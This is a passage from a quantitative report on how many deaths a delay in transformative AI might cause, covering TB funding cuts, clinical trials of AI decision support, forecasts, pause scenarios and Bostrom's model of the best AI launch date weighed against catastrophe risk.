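Access to medicine can also shrink. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American aid agency, which had paid for health workers, TB screening and support for patients. The administration ended 79% of the agency's TB awards, according to an analysis by the research group KFF, cited by CIDRAP. International donations for TB fell by 14%, from $1.1 billion to $0.94 billion.

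WHO has warned that long-term cuts could cause up to 2 million extra TB deaths between 2025 and 2035, according to MedicalBrief. That would be nearly 200,000 a year, about a sixth of the current toll. There is no clear effect in the data so far. TB deaths fell by 4% in 2025, and 13 of the 23 countries most exposed to changes in foreign aid increased their TB funding. It's too early to be confident that the damage will be small, because people whose TB went undiagnosed in 2025 may die years later.

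Total spending on TB was $6.6 billion in 2025, while UN member states had set a target of $22 billion a year by 2027. The gap of about $15 billion is just over 0.01% of the world economy. Governments could close it now if they made it a priority, so economic growth would not automatically close it.

### How AI could speed up delivery

Optimists can reply that AI would discover drugs and also remove the causes of these delays. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimates that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He also describes a dream scenario in which developing economies grow by 20% a year.

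Growth of 20% a year would make a country about six times richer in ten years (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Low-income countries now spend roughly $40 per person a year on health. If that grew in line with the economy, it would reach about $250, enough to pay for a lot of generic medicine without foreign donors. This is a better answer to the aid cuts than pointing to the world's greater wealth, because governments would be spending their own money on their own citizens. But no large country has ever sustained growth that fast. China grew about 10% a year during its fastest decades.

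Whether a treatment reaches everyone also depends on its type. Dattani and Trefethen are most hopeful about new uses for simple pills, which companies already know how to make very cheaply. They worry more about whether antibodies, gene editing and organ transplants would reach everyone who needed them. An AI that could choose between several treatments for a disease might save more people by picking a slightly worse drug that comes as a heat-stable pill.

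AI could also help organise production. Millions of AI planners could find spare factory capacity, predict shortages, and instruct newly hired workers step by step. Robots might eventually do much of the physical work. Such help would have been valuable in 2021, when manufacturers of COVID-19 vaccines ran short of bags, filters and trained staff. It would help less where governments won't pay or families don't trust the vaccine. Factories for biological drugs also usually take several years to build and license, although good planning could shorten that.

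The most immediate use of AI would be medical advice. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. AI advice in their Kenyan trial cost four US cents per patient. They also cite Kruk's finding that about 60% of the people who die of treatable conditions in poorer countries had already reached a clinic or hospital. If better decisions could have saved many of them, AI might reduce mortality without new drugs or buildings.

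Even people correctly diagnosed with TB may be unable to afford trips to a clinic or time off work. *WHO report: Global TB deaths miss 2025 goal* (Smith, 2026) quotes WHO's finding that patients' own costs are a major barrier to diagnosis and treatment.

Regulators are slowly allowing AI to take over medical decisions. In a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI can write new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which its developer says is a first in the US. The AI can treat only acne, using a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

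These pilots are tiny compared with what current AI could probably do, which suggests that adoption will lag well behind ability. But Utah loosens its supervision after a few hundred patients rather than after years of trials. If the pilots go well, other places could copy them quickly, especially where patients have no doctor to see.

### Trials of AI in patient care

The Kenyan trial tested AI advice in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private company. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training. An AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o read the officers' notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics, found that officers who had the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

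Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the AI and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days to see whether patients also did better. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range of 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

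Only six patients died in the whole trial, so it could not have shown a difference in deaths. At that death rate, researchers would need about 200,000 patients to detect even a halving of deaths, according to the formula in the section on clinical trials.

In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in fewer than a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Only 59 of 285 adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment, and the AI did not clearly raise that rate.

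Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited an AI system with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in a baby. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medicine, but the child may also need surgery. AI advice will save more lives where surgeons and medicines are available.

A stronger AI might do better than GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. The clinics were also better run than most, which left less room for improvement. Rural clinics with fewer trained staff could gain more from the advice but would find it harder to act on.

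Breast screening in Sweden has produced clearer benefits. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening in which AI selected which images needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. The cancer detection rate was 29% higher in the AI-supported group, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

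Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have become dangerous. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This shows that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial has not reported deaths, which would take many more years to count. The time AI saves radiologists may matter more for world mortality, because many countries have too few radiologists to offer screening at all.

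At least one randomised trial has found fewer deaths when AI assisted doctors. In Taiwan, an AI read the electrocardiograms of almost 16,000 hospital patients and, in one group, alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without alerts, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the AI had classed as high-risk, as one would expect if the alerts led doctors to treat them sooner.

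The trial is one of nine studies in a review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Three others, none of them randomised, reported lower mortality. In the largest of the three, nurses at 19 American hospitals monitored an AI's warnings about patients who were getting worse. Deaths within 30 days of a warning were 16% lower than at hospitals that did not have the system yet.

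Another study without random assignment, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, found that hospital mortality after AI warnings was 35% lower among patients whose doctors responded within 24 hours than among patients whose doctors did not. However, doctors may have responded less often when they thought a patient was beyond help.

AI can therefore already prevent some deaths in well-equipped hospitals. Nobody has yet shown that it does so in the clinics that could avert most of the 6 to 9 million preventable deaths, though the Kenyan trial was too small to rule out such an effect.

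### If billions of people need a treatment at once

A treatment for ageing would have far more potential patients than treatments for HIV or TB. About 40 million people have HIV, and about 11 million fall ill with TB each year. Around 1.2 billion people are over 60, most of them in low- and middle-income countries, and many younger adults would also want treatment for ageing.

High demand could make a treatment for ageing spread faster. Rich countries had little need of a malaria vaccine for their own citizens, but their governments and voters would badly want this treatment. The closest precedent is the COVID-19 vaccines, which almost everybody needed at the same time. By the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, health workers had given about 9 billion doses, and more than half of the world's population had received at least one. HIV treatment took 20 years to reach half of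 the people who needed it. But richer countries had bought most of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines, so fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

How quickly factories could meet the demand depends on the type of treatment. Supplying everyone over 60 with a pill like rapamycin, at 5 milligrams a week, would take about 310 tonnes of the drug a year. Companies make rapamycin by growing bacteria and would have to expand production greatly to reach that amount, but the world already uses roughly 40,000 tonnes of aspirin a year.

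A gene therapy for the whole body would be far harder to supply. Zolgensma, a one-time treatment for infants with a muscle-wasting disease, costs around $2 million and uses about 10¹⁴ virus particles per kilogram of body weight. At that dose, a 70-kilogram adult would need 7 × 10¹⁵ particles. A litre of cell culture typically yields about 10¹⁴, so each adult would need the output of 70 litres, and treating everyone over 60 would take 84 billion litres. The world's factories for biological drugs can hold perhaps 20 million litres at a time. Even if they made nothing else and ran 25 batches a year, they would need almost 170 years.

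Those figures are rough, and AI could help design viruses that work at much lower doses or grow much more densely. With a hundredfold improvement, the same factories could produce the needed supply in under two years. But the treatment might also need repeating, as it did in the partial reprogramming experiments in mice, and no factory can immediately switch all its output to a new product.

Treating the oldest people first would lower mortality long before everyone had the treatment. About a third of deaths now occur at 80 or older, assuming that share has risen steadily towards the UN's projection of more than half in the late 2050s. Only about 2% of the world's population, around 165 million people, is that old. If factories could make enough for 100 million people in the first year and doubled their output every year, they could supply everyone over 80 during the second year and everyone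 over 60 during the fourth. With no growth in output, supplying everyone over 60 would take 12 years.

These timings assume that people seek treatment. A treatment that visibly made old people stronger would easily attract them. The habits that leave most high blood pressure uncontrolled would also limit the use of a pill that only slowed ageing, since healthy people would need to take it for decades without feeling any different.

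## Calculating the deaths caused by a year of delay

A rough estimate of the extra deaths that would result if transformative AI arrived one year later needs only two numbers: how much faster medicine would advance with AI, and how far annual deaths would fall by a given date. Discovery, trials, regulation, ageing and delivery all affect these numbers. The formula below is a simplification made for this report, not a published estimate.

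### The formula

Suppose that medicine now advances by one unit a year and that AI raises this to *a* units a year. Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up means that *a* is 10. If AI arrives a year late, medicine advances by one unit during that year instead of *a*. It is then *a* − 1 units behind, and at the new pace it takes (*a* − 1)/*a* years to make them up. From then on, every advance arrives

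1 − 1/*a*

years later than it would have. That is half a year if AI doubles the pace of medicine and almost eleven months if AI multiplies it by ten. If AI makes no difference to medicine, *a* is 1 and the delay is zero.

Suppose also that the number and ages of people stay the same, so that annual deaths depend only on how far medicine has advanced. If medicine eventually prevents 10 million deaths a year but gets there half a year late, 5 million more people die. In general,

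extra deaths = (1 − 1/*a*) × (*D*₀ − *D*ₕ),

where *D*₀ is the number of deaths a year when AI first has an effect and *D*ₕ is the number at the horizon, the date at which the count stops. It makes no difference whether deaths fall steadily between those dates or in a few large steps.

Real populations grow and age, which would raise both numbers. People saved by medicine also die eventually, so annual deaths would climb back as they did in the earlier examples. The formula leaves this out and counts everyone who dies sooner because of the delay, even someone who would have lived only a year or two longer without it.

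### Four cases

These cases all start from 62 million deaths a year. The inputs are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Effect of AI | Acceleration factor | Fall in annual deaths by the horizon | How late medicine runs | Extra deaths from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total cure | Very large | Almost 100% | 1 year | 62 million |
| Very fast progress | 10 | 60% | 0.9 years | 33 million |
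| Moderate progress | 2 | 30% | 0.5 years | 9 million |
| Slight progress | 1.3 | 15% | 0.23 years | 2 million |

Campaigners usually have the near-total cure in mind. Merion West approvingly quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects AI to make people immortal and puts the deaths from each month's delay at 5 million, or 60 million a year. That figure is slightly too high even for a near-total cure, because nearly 6 million people a year would still die if everyone stayed young. The toll from a year's delay would be about 56 million.

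The very-fast-progress case assumes Amodei's tenfold speed-up and a 60% fall in deaths, which would prevent 37 million deaths a year. OpenAI says that vaccines against 14 pathogens have saved 154 million lives over the past 50 years, or about 3 million a year. To reach 37 million, AI would have to save twelve times as many lives a year as those vaccines. Even the slight-progress case would prevent 9 million deaths a year, three times as many as the vaccines.

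Someone who can't decide between the four cases should average their death tolls. If each case has a one-in-four chance, the expected toll is 27 million deaths, and almost nine tenths of that comes from the top two rows. A fairly small chance that AI will transform medicine therefore affects the expected toll more than the exact size of a modest improvement does.

### How far ahead to count

The acceleration factor and the fall in deaths are connected, since faster progress produces a larger fall by any given date. The recent record offers a way to link them. The worldwide age-standardised death rate fell by 30% in the 23 years to 2023. If one unit of medical progress continues to lower death rates by as much as an average year did then, the cost of a one-year delay is:

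| Acceleration factor | Counting 10 years of AI's effects | Counting 30 years | Counting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3 million | 6 million | 9 million |
| 2 | 8 million | 19 million | 24 million |
| 10 | 44 million | 55 million | 56 million |

The choice of time horizon more than triples the estimated deaths from a year of delay if AI speeds medicine up slightly. It matters much less if AI speeds medicine up tenfold, because most of the possible gains then come within a decade. The tenfold estimate, in the bottom row, is the least certain because it requires death rates to fall by nearly 80% in ten years.

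A baseline forecast supports the assumption about ordinary progress. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (2024) expects global life expectancy to rise by 4.6 years between 2022 and 2050. Under the Gompertz formula, that gain corresponds to death rates falling by about 1.4% a year, close to the recent 1.5%.

### Long waits between discovery and patients

Slow delivery, like slow trials, delays the deaths caused by a year's delay in AI but doesn't prevent them. In the formula, a fixed wait reduces the number of these deaths only because fewer years of AI's effects fall before the horizon.

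For example, suppose that AI doubles the pace of medicine and the count stops 30 years after it arrives. If new treatments reached patients immediately, a year's delay would cost 19 million lives. With a wait of 20 years, only 10 years of AI's effects fall within the period, and the cost drops to 8 million. Extending the count to 50 years brings it back to 19 million. (Ordinary research would have lowered deaths somewhat by the time AI's effects began, while a larger and older population would have raised them.)

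A long wait for treatments does change who benefits. At the mortality rates used in the section on ageing, 15% of today's 60-year-olds, 60% of 80-year-olds and almost 90% of 90-year-olds would die within ten years. If AI-designed treatments take ten years to arrive, those people will die too early to benefit, whether or not AI is delayed. Delay would instead harm people who will be ill in ten or twenty years, some of whom are healthy today or not yet born. It's therefore misleading to defend a fast schedule by pointing to patients who are dying now, unless treatments could reach them within months.

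Some of the people whom a delay would harm are willing to accept it. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her about a one-in-four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as writing that she "will wait a little longer for a cure" if waiting lets people approach the new technology more carefully.

### The same delay in life-years

Suppose a year's delay causes 31 million deaths, half the present annual total. If each of those people would otherwise have lived ten more years, a little less than the gain for Americans spared from dying of heart disease, the loss is 310 million life-years. If instead 62 million people die who would each have lived 1,400 more years, as in Bostrom's rejuvenation scenario, the loss is 87 billion life-years. The number of deaths is twice as large in the second case, but the loss in life-years is 280 times as large.

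The world's deaths in 2023 caused the loss of about 1.8 billion life-years, by the standard that global health researchers use. The ten-year case is about a sixth of that total, and Bostrom's is nearly fifty times that total. Disagreement about ageing therefore affects the life-year estimate far more than disagreement about trials or regulators does. If ageing remains untreated and each person gains 20 years, which is Bostrom's alternative assumption, all 62 million deaths would account for 1.2 billion lost life-years.

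Most of the 87 billion life-years would also fall in the distant future. The 62 million people would live about 6 billion of them over the next hundred years. The other 93% depends on medicine keeping these people at a young adult's risk of death for many centuries after that, an assumption nobody could check before deciding how fast to build AI.

### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts don't cover delay, but several predict how much AI will lengthen life or how many drugs it will produce. These predictions can be used as a rough check on both inputs.

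*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI. In June and July 2026, the panel forecast AI's benefits for health under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, so it easily counts as transformative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the median answers. The last column of this table converts them into an acceleration factor, assuming steady progress and treating the slow scenario as the ordinary pace.

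| Outcome | 2023 | With slow AI progress | With rapid AI progress | Implied acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million | 3.9 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 | 2.7 |

Raising life expectancy by 16 years requires adult death rates to fall by 75%. If the whole world followed the American forecast, a year's delay would cause about 29 million deaths by 2100, or 14 million by 2050. The median expert thus expects a much smaller reduction in mortality than Amodei does, but a larger one than in the moderate case.

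The panel's reasoning on infections is closer to the evidence on delivery than to the usual story about AI-designed drugs. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would be a major factor in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and incomes are low. Several expected AI to help by making poor countries richer. But even with rapid AI progress, the median forecast was that developing economies would grow only about 6% a year in 2050. At that rate, an economy grows to 1.8 times its size in ten years, compared with six times in Amodei's dream scenario. The experts gave a one-in-ten chance that annual growth would be 11% or more.

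The forecasts are also medians, so they don't reflect the small chance of a complete transformation, even though that chance strongly affects the average. And the experts may be too cautious about AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect much less progress than the leaders of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

Even if the company leaders are right about AI, medicine may not speed up to match. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that AI will help most in fields with fewer experimental bottlenecks, such as software and mathematics. It notes that drugs approved by 2030 will come from the present pipeline, so approvals over the next few years will be weak evidence of what transformative AI could do.

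Forecasts about drugs suggest lower acceleration factors. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter of the panel expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter expected 10%. If AI-discovered drugs add to what companies would have found anyway, a share of 50% doubles the output of new drugs and a share of 10% raises it by about a ninth, so the acceleration factor is between 1.1 and 2. It would be lower if some AI-discovered drugs replaced others that people would have found. However, a drug's sales are a poor guide to how many deaths it prevents.

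The estimate from an industry survey reported in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) is near the bottom of that range. The survey suggests that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% within three to five years. This forecast is about companies buying today's software, so it is weak evidence about the effects of AI able to run a whole research programme.

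In an actuarial estimate, the consultancy WTW (2025) added up plausible improvements in Britain over the next decade, none of which requires curing a disease. Better management of chronic disease might add six months to life expectancy, healthier habits a year, and shorter waits for treatment four months. Halving deaths linked to surgery would add less than a month. WTW concluded that a gain of a couple of years was feasible.

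The baseline forecast implies that global life expectancy will rise by about 1.6 years per decade. Adding two more years would make progress 2.2 times as fast and lower adult death rates by 27%. A year's delay would then cause about 9 million deaths, the same as in the moderate case. This calculation applies a British estimate to the whole world, and WTW calls its figures crude.

The forecasts all imply an acceleration factor well below 10: roughly 3 to 4 for those that assume rapid AI progress, and about 1 to 2 for those based on drug sales and gradual improvements in care.

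### Whether medicine could advance during a pause

In the formula, the pass-through (the share of a delay that carries over to medicine) equals 1 − 1/*a*, because medicine continues at its ordinary pace during the delay. But a pause on the most powerful general models might leave other medical AI alone. If medicine advanced by *b* units during the year of delay instead of one, it would fall behind by only *a* − *b* units, and pass-through would be

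1 − *b*/*a*.

| Pace of medicine during the delay (*b*) | Extra deaths if AI would double the pace (30% fall) | Extra deaths if AI would multiply it by ten (60% fall) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no faster than today) | 9 million | 33 million |
| 1.5 | 5 million | 32 million |
| 2 | None | 30 million |

Specialised AI is a good substitute for transformative AI only if transformative AI would not have done much better. If specialised tools could double the pace of medical progress and transformative AI could do no more, a delay would cause no additional deaths. But the same tools would barely reduce the deaths caused by a delay if transformative AI would multiply the pace by ten.

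Emilia Javorsky, the physician who doubts that superintelligence would cure cancer, believes that medical progress comes from specialised tools. In her interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she says that scientists advance medicine by building "bespoke models" for particular problems from carefully prepared data, and that ChatGPT contributes little. Most of these scientists work at small companies or universities. Her favourite example of a useful investment is UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about twenty years and measured thousands of things in their bodies. Researchers have used ordinary machine learning on its data to predict Alzheimer's disease years before diagnosis.

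Insilico's work supports her view. The company designed its lung drug rentosertib with its own specialised software, and in September 2026 it announced that the estimated biological age of patients taking the drug had fallen by about three years on average. Fortune (2026) reports a drop of up to six years on one measure. Such estimates can't yet replace survival as evidence, but the drug shows that a company can target ageing without a frontier model.

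Javorsky goes further and argues that the race to superintelligence takes money away from medicine. She puts spending on that race at more than $540 billion in 2026, compared with $7.2 billion for the US National Cancer Institute, while venture funding for biotechnology is at a ten-year low. Moving just over 1% of the larger sum would double the institute's budget. If a pause moved money into medicine, medical progress might even speed up. However, investors fund frontier AI because they expect large profits. If governments stopped it, most of them would probably look for profits elsewhere, and not necessarily in cancer research.

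The distinction between specialised and general AI is also becoming less useful. Specialised models have done best at designing molecules, predicting protein shapes and reading scans. General models write trial reports, search medical records and advise clinicians in Kenya, all of which belong to the slow stages after discovery. Forecasts of a tenfold speed-up assume AI that can choose a question, plan the experiments and learn from the results, which no model trained on one kind of data can do.

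A pause on training more powerful models would not stop anyone from using existing ones. Hospitals and drug companies are years behind what current general models can do, so medicine could continue to speed up for some time. The pause would delay medical progress only a little at first, then more as people ran out of new uses for the old models. A short pause would therefore cause fewer deaths per year of pause than a long one.

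Delaying superintelligence could delay medicine by much less. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries advance gradually. In the mid-2030s, developers stop at AI about as capable as the best human minds and use millions or billions of copies to work on safety and other problems, including disease.

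Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues that this would still be faster than many enthusiasts expect without a slowdown. In its example, they might hope for a cure for cancer by 2050, but the plan would deliver one by 2035. In their account of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say the economy would still roughly double every year.

If superintelligence sped medicine up tenfold from 2030, medicine would make 100 years of progress at today's pace by 2040. If medicine under the plan moved at twice today's pace until 2035 and ten times today's pace after that, it would make 60 years of progress by 2040. These speeds are a reasonable guess because Amodei's tenfold forecast is about AI of roughly the level that the plan allows. The 40-year gap would take four years to close at the tenfold pace, so medicine would be four years behind.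 With a 60% fall in deaths, the ten-year postponement would cause about 150 million deaths. Counting everyone who dies in ten years would give 620 million.

That is still a very large number, and it depends on a deal between two rival governments going exactly as planned. The number would also be higher if superintelligence could advance medicine much faster than human-level AI. Whether it could is hard to know, because both would have to wait for clinical trials.

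Exempting medical AI from a pause could also leave some of the danger in place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* lists biological research among the areas in which AI is changing threats to global security. A model good enough at virology to design a vaccine might also help somebody design a virus. The safest exemption would cover only tools for tasks such as reading scans, organising trials and designing ordinary drugs, so the pause might still have to include some of the most useful biological models.

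### Deaths that AI might cause

The formula counts only the people AI could save. AI could also kill people through weapons, accidents or war, and if those deaths happen at a steady rate, a year's delay means one year less of them. The net cost is therefore

(1 − 1/*a*) × (*D*₀ − *D*ₕ) − *K*,

where *K* is the number of people AI would kill in an average year.

Small disasters hardly affect the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event killed 50 people every week, it would add only 2,600 deaths a year. Doubling direct war deaths, which were roughly 100,000 to 300,000 a year between 2021 and 2024, would noticeably change only the lowest of the four estimates.

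Pandemics could matter more. Health Policy Watch's *World can halve premature deaths by 2050, Lancet Commission reports* gives an estimate of 2.5 million pandemic deaths a year, averaged over a long period in which most years have none. If AI doubled that toll by making engineered viruses easier to produce, the extra deaths would outnumber the 2 million that a year of delay causes in the slight-progress case. If AI halved the toll through faster vaccines and better warnings, the delay would cause about 1.2 million more deaths.

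A survey reported by the University of Queensland (2026) sounds more alarming but is hard to convert into expected deaths. The experts judged that, without action, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. If every catastrophe killed exactly a million people, a 10% chance of each of the 18 would mean 360,000 expected deaths a year. The real figure could be far lower, because many of the catastrophes might kill nobody, or far higher, because others might kill many more than a million.

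The forecasting panel also estimated the chance of a much worse outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A tenth of the world's population is 820 million people, so the difference of four percentage points comes to at least 33 million expected deaths, or about 1.4 million a year over the 24 years to 2050. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, expected deaths would be 14 million a year.

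| Case | Extra deaths from delay | After subtracting 1.4 million | After subtracting 14 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total cure | 62 million | 61 million | 48 million |
| Very fast progress | 33 million | 32 million | 20 million |
| Moderate progress | 9 million | 8 million | −4 million |
| Slight progress | 2 million | 1 million | −12 million |

A negative number means the delay saves lives on balance. The subtraction is crude because the experts gave separate forecasts for two worlds, and the forecasts may differ for reasons other than AI. The experts also expected some catastrophes without AI, and a powerful AI system might prevent those. Bostrom, for example, thinks superintelligence could help avoid wars and defend against new bioweapons.

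The table also uses the same level of danger for every year, which suits misuse and war but not a single large danger when developers launch superintelligence. Delaying the launch by a year would postpone any deaths the launch caused by a year, and would prevent them only if people used the time to make the launch safer.

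## How the mortality assumption changes the best time to launch AI

If safety work can make an AI launch less likely to kill everyone, the best launch date depends on how quickly that work lowers the risk and how many people die in the meantime. Bostrom has modeled this trade-off. His results depend heavily on how long people would live after a successful launch and on a simplified assumption about the current death rate.

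### The basic model

The model has a single launch, *t* years from now. Until then, everyone has the same mortality hazard. A failed launch kills everyone at once, and a successful one immediately gives everyone a much lower hazard. The best launch date is the one that gives people alive today the most years of life on average.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *m*₀ | Mortality hazard before the launch | 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which gives 40 more years of life |
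| *m*₁ | Mortality hazard after a successful launch | 1/1,400 a year |
| *p*₀ | Chance that a launch today would kill everyone | From 1% to 99% |
| *r* | Continuous rate at which safety work reduces that chance | 0.105 if the chance falls by 10% a year |
| *t*\* | Best number of years to wait | Calculated |

The average number of years that people have left is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁.

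The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the share still alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest at

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and if this comes out at zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. An equivalent rule is to launch as soon as the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). That is 18.6% if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year.

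Suppose launching AI now carries a 20% risk of a failure that kills everyone, and another year of safety work would lower that risk by two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting deprives about 2% of people, on average, of a very long life. The gain and the loss are almost equal, and the best wait is only eight months.

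These are some of the waits that Bostrom calculates:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(His table has 14.3 years in place of 31. That seems to be a copying error, since the formula gives 31.4.)

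The best launch date is latest when safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, a short wait brings most of the safety benefit, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. With a 50% chance of extinction that falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the model. Few people would accept that risk for an ordinary medical advance, but it is worth taking in the model because life expectancy after a successful launch is assumed to be 1,400 years.

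### A smaller gain or a later one

If the only alternative is never to launch, the limit on the risk of launching is 97%, given by the formula 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀. Bostrom calculates that the limit falls to 33% if ageing stays untreated and people live 60 more years instead of 1,400.

His model has no delay between the launch and the fall in mortality, but it's easy to add one. Suppose that treatments take *L* years to reach people and that the hazard stays at *m*₀ until then. After a successful launch, the average person can expect

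*V* = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*L*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*L*) ÷ *m*₁

more years, and 1/*V* replaces *m*₁ in the formula for the best wait. The table assumes an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

| Years left once treatments arrive | Lag before they arrive | Average years left at launch (*V*) | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | None | 1,400 | 97% | 8 months |
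| 1,400 | 20 years | 865 | 95% | 10 months |
| 1,400 | 50 years | 430 | 91% | 1.3 years |
| 250 | None | 250 | 84% | 2.1 years |
| 100 | None | 100 | 60% | 5.2 years |
| 60 | None | 60 | 33% | 10.8 years |
| 60 | 20 years | 52 | 23% | 14 years |
| 50 | None | 50 | 20% | 16 years |

In this model, the best wait before launching AI depends far more on the size of the gain in lifespan than on how soon it comes. A 20-year lag before treatments arrive adds only two months to the wait, even though 39% of people would die in the meantime, because the survivors live so long that they dominate the average. Cutting the gain from 1,360 years to 20 adds ten years to the wait. Increasing the gain beyond a few hundred years hardly changes the wait, which would be about five months even if people could live forever.

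The rows with smaller gains are closer to most forecasts. If people lived to 150, as Amodei expects, the average person alive today would have almost 120 years left, and the best wait would be a little over four years. If everyone gained the ten extra years that the forecasting panel expects rapid AI progress to give Americans, the best wait would be 16 years, as in the last row.

### Using actual death rates

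Bostrom's model assumes a constant mortality hazard of 2.5% a year, which among 8.2 billion people means 205 million deaths annually. The real number is about 63 million, a hazard of 0.77%. Bostrom chose 1/40 because people have about 40 years left on average, and a constant hazard has to be 1/40 a year to produce that average. People can have 40 years left on average at the lower actual death rate because most of them are young and most of their risk lies decades ahead. The constant hazard moves many of those later deaths into the next few years, which makes waiting look much more deadly than it is. Over eight years, 18% of people, or 1.5 billion, would die in the model, compared with about half a billion at the actual rate.

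A hazard that starts at 0.77% and rises by 3.7% a year, as the people now alive get older, also gives an average of 40 more years. The launch rule still works if the hazard at the time replaces *m*₀. For a successful launch that gives people 1,400 years, the best waits become:

| Risk now | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, constant hazard of 2.5% | Best wait, hazard rising from 0.77% |
|---|---|---|---|
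| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 8 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 18 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |

The change is largest in the second row. Launching immediately at a 20% risk gives people an average of 1,120 years. Waiting eight years lowers that average by 65 years with the constant hazard but raises it by 79 years with the rising hazard.

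A wait of eight years is probably slightly too short. A young population's death rate rises slowly at first and faster later, so a steady 3.7% rise is likely too steep for the next decade. If the hazard stayed at 0.77%, the best wait would be 11 years. A reasonable estimate is therefore about ten years, compared with eight months under the earlier constant hazard.

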